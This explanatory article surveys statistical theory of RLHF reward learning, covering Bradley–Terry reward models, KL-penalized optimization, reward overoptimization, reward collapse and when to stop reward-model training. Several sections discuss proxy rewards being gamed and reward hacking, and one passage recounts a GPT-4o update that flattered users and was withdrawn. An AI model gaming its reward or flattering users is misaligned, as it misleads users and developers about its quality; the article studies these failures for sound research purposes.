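# What simplified statistical models of reward learning can and cannot tell alignment practitioners

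## Reward learning and the simplified models used to study it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. The method suits qualities such as tact or helpfulness, which people easily recognize when comparing two answers but struggle to write down as a rule.

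The reward score is only an estimate of what people prefer, and optimizing it too hard can make the answers worse. Theorists have tried to calculate in advance when that happens and how much the answers improve first. They use stylized models, which are simple enough to solve mathematically but rest on assumptions known to be false in detail. People training real systems need to know which predictions transfer, meaning that they hold in systems that break those assumptions.

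### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written examples. Developers collect two responses to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Reward learning uses only the prompt, the two responses and which one was preferred, with no measure of how much better it was.

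Turning such records into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each response has a hidden number r, its reward, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

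When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one unit raises the higher-reward response's probability to 73%, and a lead of three units raises it to 95%. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities. Comparisons within a prompt therefore do not determine the zero point of the reward scale, and a score of 4 on one prompt is not evidence of a better answer than a score of 2 on another.

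To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. If they train only the new layer, the rest of the network stays fixed and turns each prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B). The reward is then a weighted sum of those features, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between chosen and rejected responses. Much of the theory covers only this simpler case. In practice, as Liu and colleagues note, developers train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights.

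More data does not remove every error in a reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model generally cannot exactly represent the reward people have in mind. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the best approximation for responses like those in the dataset, but this may not be the best one for the responses the language model produces after optimization has changed it.

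### Optimizing against the score

The learned score is the proxy reward, which developers optimize in place of people's preferences. The language model being optimized is the policy, treated here as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's parameters.

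Both methods move the distribution of responses away from where it started. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy's typical responses become more likely than they were under the old policy. If every response the new policy gives is 20 times as likely as before, the divergence is about 3 nats.

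Researchers commonly calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 regardless of the prompt or reward model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n approaches always returning the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula also overstates the divergence on a prompt that calls for a yes or a no. It is nearly exact for long free-form responses, because the same text hardly ever turns up twice among n draws. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*,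 shows that it becomes exact when every response has its own reward and the rewards spread over a continuous range.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the average reward, with β, the temperature, setting how strongly the policy holds to its starting point. This penalized problem has an exact solution, known as exponential tilting:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

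Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. At β = 1, adding one unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7. At β = 0.25, the factor is 55. If a developer instead fixes a divergence budget, the largest KL divergence allowed, the policy has the same form, with the temperature β set so that the divergence equals the budget. The exponential also amplifies the reward model's errors, so at β = 0.25 overrating a response by one unit multiplies its relative probability by 55. A reward model with a small average error on ordinary responses can therefore still produce a poor policy. In overoptimization, the proxy reward keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall.

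### What the assumptions buy

A solved model gives theorists a formula that shows the effect of each quantity, which a single experiment cannot provide. In the simplest case, the rewards of the starting policy's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting at temperature β then raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the starting policy, so the gain is σ√(2·KL). Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Mroueh proves that the same expression is still an upper bound on the gain for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

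Practitioners want help deciding how long to train the reward model, how large a divergence budget to allow, and whether to pay for another batch of comparisons. They also want warning of failures like the one in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, then withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the primary rewards, while offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new model. Expert testers, however, said that it "felt off". A useful theory would have shown the developers which measurement was missing.

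Most of the theory relies on a few simplifications. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) lets a small neural network learn the feature, but assumes a single-index model, in which the reward depends on the input only through one hidden direction, passed through a curve called the link. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drops features and gives each response an independent Gaussian reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as true reward plus error and studies how selection affects each part.

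| Simplification | Example | What it makes solvable | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian rewards | Aouad and colleagues | The largest gain possible from a given KL divergence and number of comparisons | Skewed scores, scores with more frequent extremes, and any likeness between responses |
| Gaussian inputs | Higuchi and colleagues | The number of samples a network needs to find the direction that matters | The structure of text, which is a sequence of discrete words |
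| Linear reward on fixed features | Zhu and colleagues | The fit, as a logistic regression whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons | How the reward model comes by its features |
| Single-index reward | Higuchi and colleagues | Feature learning, as a search for one direction | Rewards that weigh several separate qualities |
| Error independent of true reward | Kwa and colleagues | The effect of hard selection on true reward, from the tails of two distributions | Errors tied to quality or to a kind of response, such as undue credit for length |
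| Perfect policy optimization | Higuchi and colleagues | The final policy, as an exponential tilt | The learning algorithm, its settings and the path it takes |

The theorists acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic. In a footnote, Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training they use as their example, can keep adjusting its features during reward learning, and say they hold the features fixed "for simplicity of theoretical analysis". Kwa and colleagues write that independence between error and true reward "seems to be violated in practice".

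Independence is also hard to weaken. It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which responses of middling quality have noisy but unbiased scores and all others have exact ones. Nearly every response with an extreme score is then of middling quality, so selecting more strongly for score stops improving true quality.

The term "single-index" has a second use that is easy to confuse with the one in the table. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for a model of annotators' choices in which the probability of preferring one response depends on a single number through a link function of unknown shape. This relaxes the Bradley–Terry model, which fixes the shape in advance, but makes no assumption about how many features the reward depends on.

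### Replacing people with a gold model

Testing any of this requires the true reward of responses from an optimized policy, at many levels of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of human labellers, because the differences are small and each curve needs many points, which makes human labels too expensive. This gold model is trained on human comparisons, and its score is defined as the true reward. It labels pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learn from those labels. The experimenters then optimize a policy against one proxy alone and score the result with both models. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The dataset had 100,000 labelled comparisons, a tenth of them held back for validation.

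This saves a great deal of scoring. The evaluation by Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, or more than a million in total. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes dense human feedback throughout training as infeasible and uses an automated judge as its reference. Two of its authors checked the judge by hand at 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is good agreement, but the sample was small and the raters followed the same rubrics as the judge. An average over random steps also gives little information about the rare, extreme responses that hard optimization favours.

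Ackermann and colleagues explain that the substitution might be fair because a small model imitating a large one stands in for a large model imitating people. But Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may correlate substantially with one another. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so a proxy could share blind spots with the gold model that it would not share with a person. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model with proxies from the Qwen family, which are less closely related. Gold labels are also unnaturally consistent when the response with the higher score is always labeled as preferred. When Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of them changed. Finally, a gold model cannot reveal when annotators' choices fail to match what they wanted. Gao and colleagues name this source of overoptimization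 as the main thing their design misses.

An alternative to the gold design uses real human labels. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split a set of preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored it with both. Any mistake common among the annotators still ends up in both models. Most tests of the theory use the gold design because it is cheap, repeatable and supplies a known truth. A prediction that passes such a test has transferred from a stylized model to actual language models, but whether it also holds for human judgment remains open.

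### Four grades of success

Predictions about RLHF that do not fail outright vary widely in how well they succeed. The most convincing success was predicted before the experiment. Gao and colleagues chose a formula for the gold reward under best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). However, they had found the formula by trying out curves on earlier data, so the success came from careful extrapolation and not from any stylized model.

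A *formula fitted afterwards* is weaker evidence, since researchers can keep trying formulas until one matches. Gao and colleagues tested several formulas for reinforcement learning and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best, though its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it cannot be right there. Some results are partly predicted and partly fitted. Aouad and colleagues derived the shape of their law from theory, then set its size by fitting two constants to the measurements.

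Some models correctly predict the direction of an effect but not its size. Gao and colleagues discuss a toy model in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. The expected gain in gold reward is then a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the gold reward and noise variances. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. In experiments, gold reward does lag behind proxy reward, as the model predicts, but it also falls as proxy reward rises, which a fixed fraction rules out.

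The last kind of result is a *mechanism never tested on language models*. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a network can find the hidden direction as long as the temperature used during feature learning stays above a threshold that does not grow with the size of the input. They suggest the threshold exists because, at lower temperatures, training concentrates on a few misleading high-reward samples before the right feature has formed. The proof covers a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs. Developers can look for the same effect in a reward model with billions of parameters, but they can't use the proof to choose a temperature.

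## Deciding how long to train the reward model

A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and its developers must decide how many full passes, or epochs, to make over that set. Most stop after one or two. Two theoretical results bear on what happens with more epochs. One concerns the scores that a fully trained reward model gives to different prompts, and the other concerns responses that annotators compared only once or twice.

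### The same scores for every prompt

A reward model should score answers to "What is the capital city of New Zealand?" either high or low, because they are right or wrong, while its scores for short stories about a best friend should spread over a range. Rankings do not record this difference, since four ranked stories look the same in the data as four ranked answers about New Zealand. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) proves that a reward model trained to its optimum on rankings assigns the same set of scores to the responses for every prompt, which the paper calls reward collapse.

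In their setting, annotators rank n responses to each prompt, and the reward model gives each response a score r between 0 and 1. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

S = Σ U(rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over all pairs in which response i ranks above response j

The utility U increases with the gap in reward between the better response and the worse one. If U is the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, the training objective is the usual one.

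The proof uses the fact that S depends only on the scores and their order, not on the prompt. S therefore has the same maximum, M, for every prompt. If U curves downward strongly enough, only one set of scores reaches M, so the total over N prompts reaches its maximum, N·M, only when every prompt has that set of scores. A network flexible enough to fit all the rankings therefore does best by giving every top-ranked response the same score, every second-ranked response the same lower score, and so on. The theorem also shows that if the total falls short of N·M by at most μnε²/2, where μ measures how strongly U curves, then every prompt's scores lie within ε of the common set, apart from a constant added to all the scores for that prompt.

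Four responses with U(z) = log z make a case small enough to solve by hand. Maximizing a sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the six gaps between responses. The best response gets 1 and the worst gets 0, because stretching the scores widens every gap. By symmetry the middle two get 1 − a and a, and the product of the gaps is

a² · (1 − a)² · (1 − 2a)

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 5a² − 5a + 1 = 0, so a = 0.276. Every prompt in the dataset gets the scores 1, 0.724, 0.276 and 0.

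Under exponential tilting with a temperature of β = 0.1, the gap of 0.276 between first and second place multiplies the odds of the best response over the runner-up by about 16. The factor is the same whether the two responses are stories of nearly equal merit or a right answer and a wrong one. Song and colleagues suspect that this contributed to GPT-4's poorer calibration after RLHF (a worse match between its confidence and its accuracy), but they did not test the idea.

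The common set of scores depends on the utility. In the table, "sigmoid" is the Bradley–Terry curve. The middle column gives the solution to the four-response problem for each utility, and the last column gives Song and colleagues' results for a large number of responses.

| Utility U(z) | Scores of four ranked responses | Distribution of scores with many responses |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Half at 0 and half at 1 |
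| log sigmoid(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | At least 35% at each end |
| log sigmoid(4z) | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | At least 3.5% at each end |
| log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Beta(½, ½), densest near 0 and 1 |
| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | Uniform |

The percentages come from a lower bound on the share of scores at each end, U′(1) / (U′(0) + U′(1)), which holds for any increasing, concave utility U whose slope is finite at 0 and positive at 1. The second row is surprising because, with the standard objective and scores held between 0 and 1, the second-best of four responses ties with the best, although every annotator ranked it lower.

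Because the utility function U determines how scores are distributed, Song and colleagues propose choosing it separately for each prompt. Their prompt-aware objective uses U(z) = z for closed-ended prompts, which pushes scores to the extremes, and −1/z for open-ended ones, which spreads them evenly. For a mixed prompt, such as one asking for a capital city and some stories about it, they suggest the log-sigmoid. This requires knowing how open-ended each prompt is, which they suggest estimating by asking annotators or a language model, or by measuring how much sampled responses differ.

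### How far the experiments reach

Song and colleagues state that they derived reward collapse before they observed it. They then trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model, for ten epochs on 128 prompts from a StackExchange preference dataset. Each prompt had exactly five ranked responses, which makes ten pairs per prompt and 1,280 in all. As training went on, the five scores for each prompt converged on the same curve, which agreed with the predicted one. This is the strongest grade of success, but the conditions favored it, because a network with 1.3 billion parameters can easily memorize 1,280 pairs in ten epochs.

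Their second experiment tested the remedy on artificial data, with word count as the true reward. They made eight responses per question by cutting long answers to different lengths. The lengths were evenly spaced from 10 to 80 words for questions labelled open-ended, and clustered around 30 and 60 words for those labelled closed-ended. They added a phrase to each question to indicate its type. They then trained DeBERTa V3, a smaller language model, on 8,192 such questions and tested it on 16 others. Under log sigmoid(4z), scores for both types converged on one distribution, with the top two responses tied at 1 and the bottom two at 0. Scores also collapsed on the test questions, which the theorem does not cover. The prompt-aware objective gave the two types different score distributions.

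The experiment confirms that a developer who knows a prompt's type can give its scores a suitable shape. It does not show whether anyone can label real prompts well enough, or whether a policy trained on the reshaped scores gives better answers, since Song and colleagues did not train one. No one appears to have published an independent replication of either experiment.

Ordinary reward-model training departs from the theorem's conditions in several ways. For example, the theorem confines scores to a fixed interval, but reward models usually end in a linear layer with unlimited output, as those of Aouad and colleagues do. Without a limit, widening the gap between two correctly ordered scores always improves the log-sigmoid objective, so there is no best set of scores for prompts to share.

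The theorem also requires a complete and consistent ranking of the responses to each prompt. OpenAI's annotators came close to this for InstructGPT by ranking four to nine responses at a time, but many public datasets have only one pair per prompt. For a single pair, the result is trivial: the chosen response gets a reward of 1 and the rejected one gets 0. If several annotators judge the same pair and disagree, the best gap between the two rewards depends on how their votes split, so it can again differ between prompts.

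Finally, reward collapse requires training to reach interpolation, where the network fits every ranking in the dataset. Song and colleagues show that a reward model with fixed features can do this if it has at least as many features as the dataset has responses. The 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would therefore be enough for 819 prompts with five responses each. Training the whole network adds far more capacity, but a single pass over tens of thousands of pairs uses each comparison for only one update, which usually leaves the model well short of a perfect fit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early avoids reward collapse, but they object that the stopping point is "somewhat arbitrary" and that the model may miss other useful features.

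### A response compared only once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a different reason to stop early. Its model uses no features and gives each response its own adjustable score, unlike the linear rewards for which the same researchers had earlier proved guarantees.

In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first response has a 27% chance of losing that single comparison. If it loses, a reward model that fits the data completely predicts that the third response always beats the first, which requires an infinite gap between their scores. A policy trained only to maximize this score then always gives the third response, whose true reward is 0.

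More data does not rule out such cases if some responses remain rare. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-response problem in which the fitted model's expected loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large with probability at least 9%. This bound comes from multiplying the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once, about 37%, by the chance that the wrong response then wins, 27%.

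Very short training avoids the problem. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, one gradient step sets each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response typically wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses 269, a net of 462. If the third response beats the first in one comparison, the first response's net falls to 461 and the third's is 1, so the best response stays far ahead.

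A single step also puts the second response, at −462, far below the third, although their true rewards are equal. It would also rank a response that won 550 of 1,000 comparisons above one that won all 50. The analysis explains why stopping early protects against rare upsets, but not why one epoch should be the right time to stop, because an epoch on a large dataset contains thousands of steps.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which moves every label part of the way toward the model's own prediction after each epoch. Suppose response A beat response B, so the label starts at 1, and after an epoch the model gives A a 60% chance of winning. With a smoothing weight of 0.7, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Frequently compared pairs produce many updates, so the gap between their scores becomes accurate before their labels have moved far. The scores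 of a rare pair barely change, so the prediction stays near 50%, the label drifts toward it, and a win by the worse response loses its influence.

Training still has to stop at some point with this method. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a continuous-time version of it comes to rest only when the score gap is zero and the label is one half, so smoothing indefinitely would erase what the model had learned. Their guarantee for common pairs applies while the labels have hardly moved, which requires the smoothing weight times the training time to be much less than one. Their language-model experiments used a weight of 0.7, outside that range, so the guarantee does not explain the results.

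In those experiments, a 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and labelled comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each label was drawn at random under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the response with the lower gold reward sometimes won. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Under standard training, the test loss began to rise after one to two epochs, but with smoothing it kept falling until training converged. They then optimized a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method. The gold reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with the standard reward model but continued to rise with the smoothed one.

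That is good evidence for the remedy, but at the end of each epoch the implementation also restored the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data, which alone would limit deterioration. The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. In language data almost every response appears in only a few comparisons, so "rarely compared" has to refer to unusual kinds of response. The loss curves do not show whether those caused the overfitting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the preference data may contribute alongside chance.

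### What happens after the first epoch

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked a reward model built on Llama 2 7B over several epochs on the same Anthropic data, this time with the original human labels. During the first epoch, the model performed almost equally well on training and validation data, so it was not yet memorizing. In later epochs, training performance kept improving while test performance stalled or slipped. Accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps, just before the end of the first epoch (about 153,000 training comparisons in batches of 32).

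They also observed that scores jumped at the end of each epoch, around steps 5,000 and 10,000, while the gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed. They call this reward inflation. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the objective doesn't prevent all scores from rising together. A shared rise also cancels out in exponential tilting, so inflation by itself is fairly harmless. Developers can treat it as a warning that further training is no longer improving the model's ability to distinguish good responses from bad. Neither theory predicts inflation, because reward collapse assumes bounded scores and the rare-comparison account is about the gaps between scores.

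Wang and colleagues point to wrong labels as another cause of overfitting. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders, then averaged the gap between the rewards the models gave to the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favoured the response that annotators had rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average gap, against 96% of the 500 with the highest. A model trained only on the fifth of pairs with the lowest average gap did worse than chance, and flipping those labels improved it. A common labelling mistake would not look like a rare comparison, but a model trained to fit its data completely would memorize both.

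### The one-epoch habit

Practitioners learned by experiment to stop training reward models early, and theorists offered reasons for it afterwards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained for a single epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but additional epochs "quickly overfit the model to the training data" and clearly worsened the validation loss. Song and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both cite that paper's early stopping.

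Later recipes sometimes cite the theory to justify training for one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because such models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", and cites Zhu and colleagues. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also cites them, but it reports a test too. Training for more than one epoch drastically raised validation loss and lowered the score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models. Aouad and colleagues also used one epoch in September 2026, and chose the learning rate using pilot runs of 75,000 comparisons each.

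Other results show the limit depends on what the model is learning and how many parameters are trained. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used two epochs for models that predict numerical ratings, while *RLBFF* used three for generative reward models, which answer "Yes" or "No". *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used two epochs with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network fixed. Validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in a third. The paper used only one epoch when training the whole network, because full training overfits more easily.

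The ratings models fit the theoretical explanation well. A rating of 3 gives the model a finite target, whereas with a single recorded preference the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. Soft labels also give preferences a finite target. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a second stage of reward-model training that labels the most reliable comparisons 0.999 and reliable ties 0.5. The best score gap is then log(0.999/0.001), or 6.9, for those comparisons and zero for the ties.

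*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a strict one-epoch rule. Malik and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models with varying data, base models, learning rates and numbers of epochs, then picked the best for each combination of data and base model. Eight of the eighteen selected models had trained for two epochs. Several models trained for more than one epoch also did well when used for reinforcement learning. Other settings varied too, so the count does not isolate the effect of a second epoch, but it shows that a second epoch need not ruin a reward model.

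Some of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, reports that accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly even after five epochs. The InstructGPT warning was about loss, which depends on the reward model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose a reward model orders 70% of new pairs correctly and always scores the two responses 1 point apart. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 5 points without changing the order, accuracy remains 70% but the loss rises to 1.51. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also did worse on an accuracy benchmark.

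The right measure depends on how the developer will use the scores. Best-of-n uses only their order, so multiplying every gap by the same factor doesn't change the result. In KL-penalized training, multiplying every gap by five has the same effect as dividing the temperature by five, so the developer can undo it by raising the temperature. No single temperature can undo reward collapse, which removes differences between prompts, or a huge gap learned from one mistaken comparison. Held-out accuracy alone is therefore a poor stopping rule for a reward model meant for reinforcement learning. A developer should also track held-out loss and check whether score gaps still differ between factual and open-ended prompts.

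### Preference collapse and other namesakes

Preference collapse sounds similar but happens in the policy, and training the reward model for longer or shorter does not prevent it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the exponential tilt and assumes a perfect reward model. At a temperature of 1, the policy's odds between two responses equal the starting policy's odds multiplied by the odds of human preference. If 70% of people prefer A to B and the starting policy favours A by 90% to 10%, the optimized policy favours A by 95% to 5%. If the starting policy gives A only 1%, the optimized policy gives it 2%, even though most people prefer A. A response that the starting policy never gives stays at zero however much people like it.

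With Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues found that the starting policy's preference between two sampled responses was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much closer to 0.5. They suggest length may be responsible, because each additional word lowers the probability of a complete response. Their remedy replaces most of the KL penalty with a term that favours varied responses. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but it also made the text somewhat less predictable, raising perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Matching preferences is a debatable goal for factual questions, since the policy would give a wrong answer about as often as annotators had preferred it.

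Researchers also use "reward collapse" for failed reinforcement learning runs. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model trained with rewards for correct, short answers. Adding even a very small length-based penalty for wrong answers cut its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 88.8% to 65.4% within 800 steps, as its reasoning became too short to solve the problems. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) uses "reward mode collapse" for small models whose correctness reward fails to rise steadily while they learn easier reward patterns. Both papers used rewards from fixed rules, so there was no reward model to overtrain.

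## Asking whether the reward model has learned the right features

Training can stop at the right moment and still leave a reward model that scores answers by the wrong qualities. If annotators prefer correct answers, and the correct answers in the dataset tend to be long, a model that measures length will agree with many of the annotators' choices. Theories that treat reward as a weighted sum of fixed features cannot describe how a network comes to measure correctness or length. Training in these theories only sets the weights, so more data cannot add a quality that is missing from the list of features.

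Theorists cannot avoid this problem by including every possible feature, because there are too many. Suppose 100 numbers describe each prompt and response, and the reward is a fourth-degree polynomial in those numbers. A linear model then needs a feature for every product of up to four of them, or about 4.6 million features. With 4,096 numbers, as in LLaMA 7B, it needs about 12 trillion. A neural network can use far fewer parameters if it finds the combination of inputs that matters. The Gaussian single-index model lets theorists calculate how many samples the network needs to find it.

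### The search for one direction

In this model the input x, which stands for a prompt with its response, is a list of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. A hidden list of weights θ, whose squares add up to one, combines them into a single number:

z = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d·x_d

The reward is g(z), where g is the link. Each neuron starts with random weights w, and training has to turn them toward θ. The neuron's alignment m is the cosine of the angle between w and θ. At a random start, m is about 1/√d, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. Once the neuron has learned the direction, m is close to 1.

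The shape of the link determines how strongly the data push a neuron the right way. Theorists describe that shape with Hermite polynomials, which begin

He₁ = z,  He₂ = z² − 1,  He₃ = z³ − 3z,  He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

When z is standard normal, these polynomials are uncorrelated, so any ordinary link can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The *information exponent* p is the lowest degree that appears in the sum. Near a random start, the average push toward θ is proportional to m^(p−1), so it is steady from the beginning when p = 1 but extremely weak at first when p is high.

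The link −He₄(z) = −z⁴ + 6z² − 3 shows how much this matters. The reward is −3 at z = 0, peaks at 6 when z is about ±1.73, and falls without limit beyond that. The link's information exponent p is 4, so with d = 4,096 the first push is proportional to (1/64)³, or about 1/262,000. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) reports that the number of samples needed by ordinary gradient descent that uses each sample once grows as d^(p−1), which is d³ here.

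Squaring the rewards makes the direction much easier to find:

(−He₄)² = He₈ + 16·He₆ + 72·He₄ + 96·He₂ + 24

The squared link contains a He₂ term, which the original link lacked. Inputs with extreme z have very negative rewards, so a large squared reward is a sign that z is far from zero. A neuron trained on squared rewards is pushed with a strength proportional to m instead of m³.

The *generative exponent* is the lowest degree that any transformation of the reward can produce. For −He₄ it is 2. It cannot be 1 because the link has the same value at z and −z, so every transformation of it does too and has no He₁ term. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced this exponent and showed that about d samples contain enough information to find the direction, but that two broad classes of efficient algorithm need at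 least about d^(k/2) samples when the generative exponent is k, so the two counts agree at k = 2.

The table applies the growth rates to −He₄. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between columns means anything.

| Dimension d | One pass over the raw rewards, d³ | Best method using only correlations with the raw rewards, d² | Transformed rewards, d |
|---|---|---|---|
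| 100 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 69 billion | 17 million | 4,096 |

Training can transform the rewards without anyone planning it. Tsiolis and colleagues analyse gradient descent that takes two steps on each batch, and the second step contains powers of the reward. The number of samples needed to learn a polynomial link grows roughly in proportion to d if the learning rate of the first step is large enough, but goes back to d^(p−1) if it is too small.

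*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that for symmetric links, high noise can open a large gap between the number of samples that suffice in principle and the number that efficient algorithms need, even where the exponents look favourable. This may be relevant here because the link −He₄ is symmetric and human preference labels are noisy.

### Weighting samples by their reward

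Higuchi and colleagues use these tools to ask how a reward model should learn when a policy will later concentrate on its highest scores. Each sample's label y is the true reward plus noise drawn uniformly between −τ and τ. They weight each sample by exp(y/β₁), where β₁ is the feature-learning temperature, so samples with higher labels count for more.

In the first stage, the output weights of their two-layer network keep their random starting signs while each neuron adjusts its direction, one fresh sample at a time. The main part of each update is proportional to the weighted label, which expands as

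y·exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

The weighting therefore brings in the squared reward automatically. For −He₄, the y² term gives a push of strength 192/β₁ at high temperatures, where 192 is the average of He₄²·He₂. The number of samples needed to move away from the random start then grows as β₁²·d, so doubling the temperature quadruples that number.

Above the temperature threshold, which does not depend on d, a constant fraction of the neurons find the hidden direction with high probability. Earlier analyses required the temperature to rise with a power of log d, which would make the weights nearly equal in high dimensions and lose most of the benefit.

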